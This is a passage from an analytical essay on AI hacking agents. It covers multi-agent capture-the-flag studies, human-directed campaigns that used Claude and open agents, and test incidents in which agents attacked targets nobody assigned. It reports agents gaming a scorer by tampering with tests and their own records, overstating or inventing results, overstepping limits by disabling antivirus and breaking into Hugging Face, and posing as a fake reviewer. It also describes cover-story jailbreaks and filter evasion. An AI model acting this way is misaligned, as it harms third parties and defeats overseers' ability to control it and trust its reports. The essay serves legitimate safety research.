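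*Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) compared a lone agent, a pair in which an evaluator could reject the first agent's proposed actions, and a team that also had a planner. Each design attempted 30 web challenges three times with GPT-5, and each solved 19 of them at least once. Adding roles made success more reliable. The lone agent succeeded in 45 of its 90 runs, the pair in 50 and the full team in 53. The full team also needed fewer steps and cost about a third less per challenge.

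Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, also solved 19 challenges, with one run at each. It could have created its own subagents but rarely did. GPT-4.1, working alone, solved nine. So in this experiment, a newer model increased the number of challenges solved, while roles mainly made the results more consistent and cheaper.

### Role text, shared memory or tools

Each of these systems gives its agents a role description, only part of the information and a set of tools. The removal tests provide good evidence about tools, fairly good evidence about memory and almost none about the wording of roles.

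Incalmo provides the clearest evidence that tools help, and the documents in Zhu and colleagues' system served a similar purpose. On memory, *MazeRunner* (2026) reports that an attack team completed only 58.8% of its sub-tasks without its shared store of tasks and clues, because the agents forgot what they had found and searched the same places again. *Staying on the Attack Path* (2026) describes a system that keeps a structured record of facts and intentions. Without the module that recommends tactics, the system still solved the same tasks but took more rounds. The paper therefore credits the record with making long attacks possible, though it bases this mainly on a comparison with a different system that lacked one.

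Removing the Reviewer reduced the MazeRunner team's performance even more than removing the store. But the Reviewer was also the team's only means of noticing mistakes, so removing it took away a stage of checking as well as a role. The researchers also used only five targets, all of which the complete system had already broken into, so any run that failed by chance would have looked like an effect of the removal.

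Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the role text in *Beyond Division of Labor*, but on maths and science problems. Each team had a Planner, an Executor and a Reviewer, all copies of one model. In the neutral version, all three received the same prompt, which said only that they were three agents solving a problem together. The number of agents, their order and their budget were the same in both versions.

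Without roles, the agents stopped dividing the work, and each usually gave its own complete answer. Their first answers were as accurate as those of teams with roles. After a wrong answer, an automatic marker could flag the error and give the team a hint, and the teams differed in how often they then corrected it. With the model Gemma 4 on competition maths, the team without roles corrected 61% of its failures, and the team with roles corrected 22%.

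The Reviewer seems to have caused much of this gap by holding answers back, which left its team with fewer hints. In a smaller run, the researchers kept every role prompt but submitted the team's answer in each round whatever the Reviewer decided. The correction rate rose from 20% to 61%.

A role prompt can therefore matter a great deal because of the decisions it assigns, even when the expertise it describes adds nothing. Whether this holds for break-ins is uncertain. Three copies of a model can each solve a maths problem from the same page, but an attack often depends on information that only one agent has seen. Agents also seldom get a hint after a failed attack.

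### Goal-directedness within a role

People supplied the aim in all these experiments, and the division of labour in most of them. A high success rate shows that a team is competent at pursuing a goal it was given, but it is no evidence that the agents would attack anything without being asked or that they have goals of their own.

The way Incalmo and CAESAR handle failure is more revealing. Unlike an attack script, both systems changed their method when it failed, which is modest evidence of goal-directedness. In Incalmo's run on the Equifax simulation, the planner took over a web server that led nowhere, then took over another, found login details there and used them to reach the databases. CAESAR's team switched from direct to indirect questions after the simulated executive had caught it in each of the first three rounds.

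However, some of the persistence came from the software. CAESAR's code opens a new round after a failure and uses the record of what went wrong to score the next set of plans. A model that only did its assigned part each time would therefore look persistent. Software can also make a team look less persistent than it might otherwise be, as with David and Gervais' orchestrator, whose team had no chance to try a second idea. Before drawing conclusions from a team's persistence, or lack of it, an investigator needs to know what the code made the team do and what it prevented.

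The agents were also less single-minded than one would expect from their success rates. Incalmo's planner sometimes stopped after obtaining one important asset, although it could have asked for routes to the others. In one of Bouchari and colleagues' failed runs, an agent working alone found a way past a website's filter, never used it and spent many of its remaining steps searching through image files. The agent seems to have pursued the flag poorly, but its prompt had told it to be systematic, and it may have been doing what a systematic investigator does.

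### The experiment nobody has run

Yang and colleagues tested a team with neutral roles on maths, but nobody appears to have done the same with an attack team. The experimenter would give every agent the same plain prompt and leave the aim, tools, documents, memory and order of work unchanged. If the team still changed its approach after failures, that persistence could not come from role descriptions such as "General" or "expert hacker".

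Such a test is easy to get wrong because role prompts often carry other information. When Yang and colleagues deleted the roles and the marker's feedback together, Gemma 4's correction rate was only 5%. The missing feedback caused the low rate, but that result alone would have suggested that the roles were essential.

A harder test would give one agent a role that conflicts with the team's aim. The task might be to capture the flag, while that agent's role is to close the case as soon as the team has proved that a weakness exists. If the team stops there, the role is controlling what it does, but if the other agents carry on without that member or try to persuade it to continue, the aim is in control.

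CAESAR would be a poor system for this second test because its code gives the other agents no way to bypass the Validator. A system like ARTEMIS, where the supervising agent can start and dismiss subagents, would leave more of the choice to the models. The framework in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported, where Claude divided up the work for its subagents, would also leave more of the choice to the models.

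## Campaigns that human operators ran through AI agents

Attackers have also run teams of agents against real organisations. The best-documented cases are the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 and the attack on Taiwanese government systems that Dream reported in August 2026. People directed both, and the reports give some idea of which decisions those people made themselves.

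### The espionage campaign

Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days tracing it, closing accounts as it found them. It attributed the campaign to a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

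The operators spent little time on the decisions they kept for themselves. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, from the first scan to exploring the network after the break-in, while an operator spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, and an operator spent five to twenty minutes approving what to take. Operators also authorised the use of stolen passwords to reach further machines.

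SANS, a security training organisation, says humans intervened only four to six times in the entire campaign. That seems too low for about 30 targets with a separate approval before each break-in. Anthropic sometimes uses "campaign" to mean the attack on a single target, and the figure makes more sense as a count per target.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, based on the pace, volume and pattern of its activity, but did not explain the calculation. The share of work is also a poor measure of control, because someone who spends ten minutes choosing a victim does very little of the work but sets its purpose.

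Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything. Announcing unchecked success is only weak evidence of role-playing, because language models also make things up when summarising a meeting.

### The attack on Taiwan

Dream worked from the attackers' archive of 1,395 documents, which the agents had produced during the operation. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* dates the attack to 1–4 July 2026. The attackers used two free agent programs, Hermes and OpenClaw, to run up to eight subagents at once, in 12 waves. The agents mapped 21 connected government systems, took over 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records.

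The system also had research phases, called "Learning Cycles" in its files, in which it searched public security research for methods that suited the target's software. It used the results in the next wave. It ranked possible routes with a formula that, according to SecureWorld, multiplied the share of a route's steps that the system had already confirmed by the probability of an insurmountable obstacle. The second factor must be the probability of no such obstacle, since otherwise a likely obstacle would raise the score. A route with three of its four steps confirmed and a 10% chance of an obstacle would then score 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68.

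The system gave its most successful route a 99% chance of working, and the route worked for 84 of the 85 accounts, or 98.8%. The first figure is the chance that the route would work at all, and the second is the share of accounts it worked for, so their closeness does little to confirm the forecast, though SecureWorld treats it as confirmation.

The system discarded seven false leads and accepted findings only after six rounds of checking. This looks more like a real attempt to break in than Claude's record does. However, people had built much of that effort into the harness, so the agents' persistence is only partly their own, as with CAESAR. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* quotes Dream as writing that such a system "demands careful adjustment to the specific task". Dream cited the ranking formula, the self-correction and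 the research phases as examples of the system's sophistication.

Little else is known about the operators. The agents' internal status reports were in Simplified Chinese, which mainland China uses, and their analysis of the target was in Traditional Chinese, which Taiwan uses. Dream concluded that the operator was a Chinese speaker but named no state or group. A language model usually writes in the language of its instructions, so the Chinese text is evidence about whoever wrote the prompts, though someone could have faked it.

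Taiwan's digital ministry described a "hybrid approach" in which people played a larger part than in Dream's account. Both accounts may be right, because the agents' workspace would not necessarily show what a person did by hand from another computer. The ministry's investigation may also have covered a longer period. *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026) dates the ministry's first warnings to 20 July, more than two weeks after the four days that Dream described.

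### What "autonomous" means

In both reports, an agent acts autonomously when it takes steps without waiting for someone to approve them, whether or not it chose the aim. Anthropic writes that at one technology company the attackers "directed Claude to independently query databases", meaning that the attackers gave the order and Claude carried it out without waiting for them to approve each step.

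| Decision | Espionage campaign | Attack on Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| First targets | Human operators | Human operators, probably |
| Which weaknesses to try | Claude | The agents, using the attackers' formula |
| Moving from scouting to breaking in | A person approved it | The agents, apparently |
| Using stolen passwords on other machines | A person authorised it | The agents, apparently |
| Which data to take | A person made the final choice | Unclear |
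| Further organisations to attack | Human operators | Unclear |

On this evidence, the agents in Taiwan had more freedom in how they attacked, but probably no more influence over the purpose of the attacks. Cris Thomas, of the code security company Semgrep, told Blanchard and Satter that somebody had to choose the targets and set an objective. He thought a capable operator had been in charge.

Later descriptions often omit this distinction. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) calls the espionage campaign "fully automated" and "self-directed", although Anthropic described people approving the main steps. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* said that China had launched the attack and that "eight AI models" had assembled the hacking tool. Dream had not blamed any state,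 and its figure of eight was the largest number of agents running at once.

Agents could become far more autonomous in this sense without choosing their own aims. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* warned in March 2026 that systems able to automate months-long cyber campaigns might be only years away. If an intelligence officer picked the target, such a campaign would still serve the officer's goal, even if it ran unsupervised. Conversely, an agent that had to ask permission before every step could still propose a target nobody had thought of.

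The hardest part of the Taiwanese case to classify is its spread to suppliers, a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. Dream wrote that "the attacker" expanded the operation, a phrase that could mean a person or the system. If the operators had listed these organisations, the agents were carrying out an assignment. If the operators had asked only for access to the government, the agents may have added the suppliers as an instrumental subgoal, to get in through them. Scanning energy companies is less obviously useful for getting into the government, so if the agents chose them unprompted, that would be better evidence of an aim nobody had assigned. The operators' original instructions could settle this, but Dream declined to share its data with Reuters.

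### Doubts about the evidence

Many security researchers were unimpressed by Anthropic's report. The website remio quotes Jeremy Kirk, an analyst at the threat intelligence company Intel 471, who found it "odd" that the 13-page report lacked the usual contents of such documents. Jonathan Allon of the security company Palo Alto Networks called the operation a "bog standard attack". *Anthropic's AI Attack Story* describes what critics found missing, including a list of victims, code samples and indicators of compromise (technical traces that other organisations can use to check whether the same attackers have been in their systems). Some critics thought the report looked like marketing.

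Outsiders cannot check how many organisations the group attacked, or who approved what. Anthropic says it shared information with the affected organisations, the authorities and industry partners, so it may have more evidence than it published. Samples of malicious code would have helped outsiders less than usual, because the attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools.

Allon's criticism is compatible with Anthropic's main claim, which is that a model operated the tools, whether or not the tools were new. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* defends the report on similar grounds, arguing that the attackers had put their effort into the software that connected familiar tools to Claude. (Irregular tests models for AI developers, so it is not a disinterested judge either.)

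It is less clear how much of the campaign was ordinary automation. Anthropic argues that the pace of several operations per second proves that a model was working by itself. A person could not have worked that fast, but a conventional script easily could. SANS gives the pace as "thousands of requests per second", far above the figure in Anthropic's full report. Anthropic also describes the division of labour in two ways. In one passage, Claude breaks the attack into tasks for its subagents. In another, "orchestration logic" tracks the attack, moves it from phase to phase and combines Claude's results. If that logic was conventional code, some of what looks like Claude's long-term planning was the operators' programming.

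Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see the attack, because it sells Claude and making Claude look powerful helps to advertise it. Near the end of its report, Anthropic argues that the abilities the attackers used also make Claude crucial for defence. But it had little to gain by admitting that the attackers had talked Claude into spying and that Claude had invented some of its findings, and these admissions make the rest of the report more believable.

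Dream sells security to governments. Amir Becker, its strategy chief, emphasised in Lagonsin's article that every component of the Taiwanese operation was publicly available. Dream's blog post emphasised how much skilled tuning the system had needed. Both claims are probably true, but the first is more useful for selling Dream's services, and the second gives the human operators more credit.

### A false role or false facts

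Companies often hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. In the espionage campaign, the operators lied about who they were and what the work was for, and they also gave copies of Claude personas and jobs on a penetration testing team. Anthropic calls this cover story role-play. Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack* combines the lie and the assigned role, stating that the attackers tricked Claude into thinking it was itself a security firm.

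The lie and the persona support different explanations of Claude's behaviour. If the persona led Claude to comply, then Claude broke into systems because it took itself to be a penetration tester and that is what penetration testers do, and it would have refused in another role. The Taiwanese case seems to fit this explanation. The models there refused to carry out attack steps until the operators presented the whole operation as authorised testing.

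The other explanation is that Claude was trying to do legitimate work throughout, and the operators deceived it about the facts. Suppose a burglar tells a locksmith that he has lost the keys to his house, and the locksmith opens the door. The locksmith is doing his normal job with a false belief about who lives there. He has not taken on the role of a burglar, and on Ward and colleagues' account of intention he did not intend to help with a burglary. The refusals in the Taiwanese case fit this explanation equally well, because the story about authorised testing removed the reason to refuse.

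Many of the tasks may not need either explanation, because most looked harmless in isolation. Claude might have summarised a scan for anyone who asked. Irregular points out that no clever sentence put the model into an "obviously offensive mindset". The cover story may have mattered only for the few requests that looked suspicious on their own.

An experimenter could separate the effect of the role from the effect of the facts by varying them independently on a practice network. Some agents would be given the persona of a penetration tester, and others would remain ordinary assistants. Each would receive a letter of permission, apparently from the network's owner. Half of the agents in each group would find proof that the letter was forged, and the other half would find nothing wrong with it.

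| | The permission holds up | The agent learns that the permission is forged |
|---|---|---|
| Tester persona | Attacks on either explanation | Carries on if the role controls it; stops if it was trying to do legitimate work |
| Ordinary assistant | Declines if only the tester role calls for attacks; attacks if it was trying to do legitimate work | Declines or stops on either explanation |

A conscientious tester would also stop on discovering a forgery, so stopping might be part of the role. The experimenter should therefore use a persona that does not call for stopping, such as a technician whose instructions leave all questions of permission to a colleague. The experimenter should also give a separate copy of the model the same evidence and ask whether the letter is genuine. Otherwise, an agent that missed the forgery would look like one that ignored it.

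The espionage campaign provides a little evidence of this kind. Some of Claude's work fitted the cover story badly. In one case, it created a hidden account for later access and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. A tester might create such an account, with permission, to demonstrate a weakness, but has little reason to rank a client's secrets by their usefulness to a spy. Anthropic describes no occasion when Claude recognized the story as false and stopped. It says the sustained nature of the attack eventually led to its detection.

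This counts somewhat against the idea that Claude was firmly committed to legitimate work, but how much depends on what each copy knew. A subagent told to sort a table may not have known where the table came from, and Anthropic says that the copies doing individual tasks could not see the wider malicious purpose. A copy that kept track of an attack over several days had more information about it. The most useful evidence would be that copy's chain of thought when it met something that did not fit, but Anthropic's report does not include it. If the copy noticed the problem and went on because "a tester would", it was probably following the role. If it looked for an innocent explanation and found a plausible one, it was more likely deceived.

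The two explanations also suggest different remedies. An agent that aims to do legitimate work but lacks the facts would benefit from a reliable way to check permission with a system's owner. An agent that does whatever its role requires might carry on even if the check failed. Irregular recommends that developers restrict their most capable models and features to customers whose identities they have verified. This would help in either case, provided that operators found it harder to get past the identity checks than to deceive Claude.

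## Tests in which agents attacked without being asked

In the espionage campaign and the attack on Taiwan, people told agents to carry out the break-ins. Agents have also attacked systems that nobody asked them to attack. The best records of this come from tests, where researchers have the complete prompts and can sometimes rerun the situation with changes.

### Office work at a mock company

Irregular's researchers gave the agents at their mock company three kinds of routine work. The agents ran on publicly available models.

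| Task | Agents | Pressure in the prompts | What some agents did | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a fact in the company wiki | A lead agent and an analyst | The lead agent should be "ruthless about the requirements" and have the analyst "creatively work around any obstacles" | Exploited a flaw in the wiki and read a restricted report | No rate given; the examples come from several runs |
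| Save files to a backup server | One agent | Downloads are "highly urgent"; "Don't accept errors for any reason" | Switched off virus protection and saved malware | Agents usually stopped when the software blocked the file; Irregular describes one success |
| Turn a technical document into a social media post | An author and a reviewer | The author must not stop until the post is out; the reviewer should accept posts "without too much critique" | Disguised a password so that a filter would miss it | Agents refused in most runs; the most elaborate disguise was rare |

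In the wiki scenario, a user asked when the chief executive would step down and who would take over, and only a restricted report contained the answer. The analyst gave up when the wiki refused it access, and it looked for weaknesses only after the lead agent ordered it to. Its prompt and the user's question had not changed, so it looks more like the analyst was obeying an order than that it was determined to get the answer.

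The lead agent also told the analyst that the board was furious. None of the prompts mentioned a board, so the agent apparently made it up. A writer might invent the same detail in dialogue for a bullying manager, but someone who wanted a subordinate to try harder might also invent it. We therefore can't tell from this detail whether the agent was playing a part or pursuing a result.

The backup agent had no manager to push it. In the researchers' scenario, its user was an intruder in the company's chat system who asked it to download a file, but virus protection blocked the download. The agent tried to switch the protection off but lacked permission. It searched some nearby files, found an administrator's password, used it to switch the protection off, and finished the download. Researchers testing for goal-directedness look for this kind of adaptation, although the prompt had also told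 the agent not to accept errors.

Irregular says the attacker in this scenario describes the request as urgent, but the request it published is a single polite line. All the urgency came from the company's system prompt.

In the social media scenario, the user did ask for something harmful, a public post containing login details. He said that management had approved it and warned that the company would lose money if anything was missing. The agents came up with getting past the filter themselves. Often they didn't reach that step, because the reviewer agent refused to publish a password and the author agent, whose prompt forbade it to stop, kept arguing. In one exchange, the reviewer gave in after the author wrote that if management had approved this for a "demo system", the decision was "above our pay grade". The user's request hadn't mentioned a demo.

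### The four suggested factors

Irregular suggests that four things contributed to these attacks: freedom to run any command or program, a "sense of agency" encouraged by the prompts, obstacles and cues in the agents' surroundings, and agents encouraging each other. Irregular uses "sense of agency" for the effect of telling an agent that its task is vital and that it should solve problems creatively, but the researchers did not measure any corresponding state in the agents.

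Every scenario let at least one agent run code, so the experiments offer no comparison with agents that couldn't. The wiki and backup attacks required running code, but the simplest ways of disguising the password required only the ability to write.

There is some evidence that the prompt's wording mattered. When the backup agent explained why it would try to get past the virus protection, it repeated the prompt's statement that downloads were urgent and important. But agents with the same prompt usually stopped, so the wording was not enough by itself. We don't know how often an agent with a calmer prompt would have carried on.

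The wiki's refusal page was a particularly tempting obstacle because it invited readers to report security weaknesses and pointed to a list of earlier ones, but it also stopped the agents from finishing their work. An agent pursuing the answer would look for another way in regardless of what the page said, while an agent that had slipped into the role of a security researcher should respond more to the mention of weaknesses. Replacing the page with a plain notice that the report was unavailable would help separate these explanations.

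The backup agent acted alone, so agents can attack without being asked even when they get no feedback from one another. Feedback made things worse in the wiki scenario. In the social media scenario, it helped in most runs, where the reviewer prevented the leak, but in some runs the author agent wore the reviewer down.

Irregular doesn't report any control conditions, say how many runs it did, or name the models. It warns that changing "be creative" to "be creative but not malicious" is not a reliable fix, which may well be true, but it describes no test of this. The experiments show that such attacks can happen under fairly ordinary prompts, but not which of the four factors caused them.

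I would still call much of the wiki attack role-following, because the lead agent behaved like the manager in its prompt. The prompt also came close to ordering the attack, since an agent can read "work around any obstacles" as permission to bypass security controls. A human analyst would probably assume that the manager didn't mean that. The backup attack looks more like the pursuit of an assigned goal, because the agent's only role was "an agent operating a Windows backup server".

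### The UK AI Security Institute's test

At Irregular's mock company, hacking was never the job. In AISI's July 2026 test it was. Seven models attempted capture-the-flag challenges on two practice networks. AISI later counted 19 unsanctioned actions, spread over 10 of the 122 runs. Combining its figures with those in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives this breakdown:

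| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The figure of 19 counts actions, not runs or separate incidents. Most of these actions were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

That agent searched the public internet for words related to the challenge's setting. It found an open-source software project that it apparently took to be part of the challenge, and tried to get malicious code accepted there. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code ran it in an isolated environment, which the agent briefly gained access to. The project's maintainer rejected the code. Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic considered the behaviour severe.

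According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI's technical report listed five possible contributing factors, including the disabled safeguards, the internet access the agents were deliberately given and the lack of explicit rules about what they must not do online. AISI's shorter public account also cites the difficulty of the task, errors in some of the prompts and the agent's persistence.

The disabled safeguards and the open connection explain why nothing stopped the agent, but not why it chose a stranger's project. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote on his blog that the two together made attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising". Yet five of the seven models made no such attacks in 44 runs. Some of them may have lacked the skill, so this is only modest evidence that Mythos 5 was more willing.

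### One agent with several names

The passage Willison quotes from AISI's technical report describes one agent that created a second account and posed as another human. The agent had not coordinated with anyone, though Willison also wrote that "a second agent" had pretended to review the malicious code. According to a summary of the agent's reasoning, it wanted the endorsement to look independent.

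Separate agents did communicate in the same incident, through public offers and accounts that one agent left for others. That agent also left instructions for reusing the accounts, which makes this more deliberate than just leaving something useful behind. But AISI does not describe the first agent adjusting its plans in response to the later ones, which Bratman's account of acting together would require. AISI also did not cite the later agents' help in explaining the worst attack.

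### Whether the agent thought its victims were real

In the worst run, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas" and wrote that they were part of the exercise. If it believed this, it was mistaken and did not intend to attack real people.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this at AISI. In a long run, the harness periodically replaces the model's record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code and added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. They then let Mythos 5 continue, while another program made up realistic responses to its commands so that nobody could be harmed. They also gave the model the same summary and asked it whether the attack would hurt anyone.

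With about four added facts, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With 16 added facts, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

A simple mistake about who was real can't explain these results, because correcting the mistake should have stopped the attack. The instruction was much more effective than the facts at stopping attacks. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm.

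Mythos 5 often had poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it concluded that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the most likely motive was to finish the task, although they had no access to the training records that might confirm it.

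Anthropic found something similar when it investigated four other incidents, all in hacking exercises from one outside supplier. According to the prompts, the agents had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic at first said that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September 2026, it admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

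For that investigation, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the agent's actions, one at a time and without the surrounding story. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the agent had clearly recognised such signs in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the context had biased the agent's reading of the evidence.

I don't think this comparison shows what kind of bias it was, because removing the context removes both the agent's goal and the story of the exercise. A contestant in a treasure hunt expects the organisers to have planted everything he finds, so a model playing such a contestant would be suspicious of real evidence too. Järviniemi and colleagues' comparison is better in this respect because the model had the whole summary in both conditions. But asking the model a question turns it from a contestant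 into an adviser, so its role still changed along with its task.

### How recently someone said stop

Anthropic also edited what Mythos 5 saw at particular moments. When the agent was shown evidence that its surroundings were real, shortly before it committed to publishing the package, it wrote that they might be real in about 88% of runs, compared with about 11% without the evidence. It acted outside the exercise in roughly 45% of runs with or without this evidence. But when the latest result included an explicit statement that a server was live on the public internet, the agent never continued with its original plan, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

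Anthropic's single line stopped the attack, although AISI's 16 facts had not. Position may explain some of the difference, since Anthropic put its line in the newest result and AISI's facts were part of a long summary. Anthropic's other experiments also suggest that position matters. A reminder to leave all other systems alone stopped the agent in 90% of runs if it was the last thing the agent read, but in only 40% if the agent had taken three turns since reading it.

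Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect", and neither of the main explanations fits it well. An agent determined to get the flag should try to get around a reminder however recent it is, and one playing a law-abiding contestant should remember the rules for more than three turns. The agent may partly have been continuing what it was already doing.

### How common the behaviour is

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges to test whether the July attack was a fluke. Each began with a summary of failed attempts and named a permitted target. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it didn't, the main reason in its chain of thought.

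| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attempting it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

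Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 probably scored zero for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly judged the attack impractical, so it might attack if doing so were easier.

The low figures for Anthropic's newer models are encouraging but hard to interpret, because those models raised the possibility that someone was testing their behaviour much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. GPT-6 Astra's behaviour is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it correctly described the results of its commands as made up. An agent that correctly describes its victims as fictional may still be dangerous if it describes real ones the same way, as Mythos 5 did in July.

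### Smaller cases at Anthropic

Agents also work around restrictions in less dramatic cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) groups a set of these into four categories. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies.

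Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than in its earlier cybersecurity incidents. It withheld the organisations' names and some details to avoid exposing their weaknesses, so outsiders have less evidence for explaining what happened.

Getting around a tool's limit looks like an ordinary instrumental subgoal. An agent that needs a page its tool can't fetch finds another way to get it. It doesn't have to be hostile or playing a hacker to do this. Irregular's backup agent showed the same pattern at much higher stakes.

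In a stranger case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, used a form to send a police department a tip about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). It claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description in the area" and left the fields for a name and contact details blank. The agent had no barrier to get round. The form was for witness accounts, and models are good at supplying text that fits. I think role-following explains the content of the tip better than any wish to mislead the police does, though it doesn't explain why the agent submitted it.

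### Means, boundaries and mistakes

An unrequested attack can happen in at least three ways. The agent may attack as a means to its assigned goal, exceed the limits of a role that permits some attacks, or mistake a real target for a simulated one. A different change should stop the attack in each case.

| Explanation | Clearest example | Change that should stop it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A means to the assigned goal | Irregular's backup agent | Supply the wanted file by another route | Irregular describes no such test |
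| A permitted role going too far | Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's investigation | Make clear that nobody authorised this target | The rate of attacks fell significantly |
| Taking reality for an exercise | An internal Anthropic research model | Let the agent discover that the target is real | It stopped in the incident, but continued in most reruns |

Opus 4.7 correctly identified the company it attacked as real, but treated it as a legitimate target because it had the same name as the fictional company in the exercise. The internal research model, by contrast, spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and concluded that it was looking at a replica of the whole internet.

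Agents sometimes attack while showing little determination. In another of Anthropic's cases, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, found that it couldn't, and then broke into outside systems. Someone who saw only the break-ins might have thought it was the most persistent of the four agents.

Mythos 5's attack on the software maintainer does not fit neatly into any one row. The exercise gave it the role of an attacker, and nobody had told it where that role ended. It also wrote that its victims were simulated. But it continued the attack despite strong evidence that they were real, and it kept finding new approaches when people turned it away. I think it is best described as pursuing the flag, which AISI had assigned, by means that AISI had not assigned. Its claims that the people were simulated seem to have been more an excuse for the attack than a cause of it.

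The researchers could check this by rerunning the scenario and giving the agent the flag just before it submits the malicious code. If it kept pressuring the maintainer, it would be acting for some reason other than getting the flag, perhaps because it was playing a hacker or just because it tended to continue what it had started.

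## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In AISI's July test, one agent was responsible for most of the unsanctioned actions. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face the same month, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying what the agents had written. The researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought.

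### From a test to an attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures hacking skill. Each agent gets a program with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve a flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of these tasks are unintentionally impossible. OpenAI started launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and the others apparently ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

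On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible left a request for ideas in OpenAI's internal software store. Other agents found the request and replied, and 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages within three hours. One agent soon proposed a way to calculate the flag for any task, and another confirmed within about four hours that it worked.

The agents could have submitted those flags and passed, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how they had obtained them. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to search their transcripts and fail any agent that had found its flag in the wrong way. They called an agent "poisoned" once a calculated flag appeared in its transcript. Large teams of agents therefore spent days trying to make their results look legitimate by tampering with the programs, the scoring and the records of their own actions.

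The attack on Hugging Face began as a side project. On 9 July, the agent that had founded the message board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face, which recorded another model's attempts at a similar benchmark, and asked whether anyone had login details. The next day another agent found some that people had left exposed online. Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to read private files on the company's servers, and hundreds of agents left their other projects to join in. By that afternoon, about 60% of the traffic on the board concerned the attack.

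About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Early on 12 July, a large share of them, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. METR does not know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

### Evidence of a goal

The attack was several steps removed from the assigned task. The agents were trying to pass, they thought that passing meant getting around a suspicious scorer, and they hoped that records on Hugging Face would show how such scorers worked. A model playing the role of a hacker might also have broken in, but fictional hackers typically want money or secrets. The agents' focus on the scorer is easier to explain if they were trying to pass.

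The agents' mistake about the scorer is also evidence that they were pursuing a goal. Someone with a goal acts on what they believe will achieve it, even when they are wrong, and these agents worked for days on a problem that OpenAI had never set them. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an interview (Dwarkesh's *Ajeya Cotra*) that she thinks the agents got the ideas for their projects from the ExploitGym paper, not from habits learned in training. She expects that if the paper had described people checking the results, the agents would have launched equally ambitious projects to fool those people.

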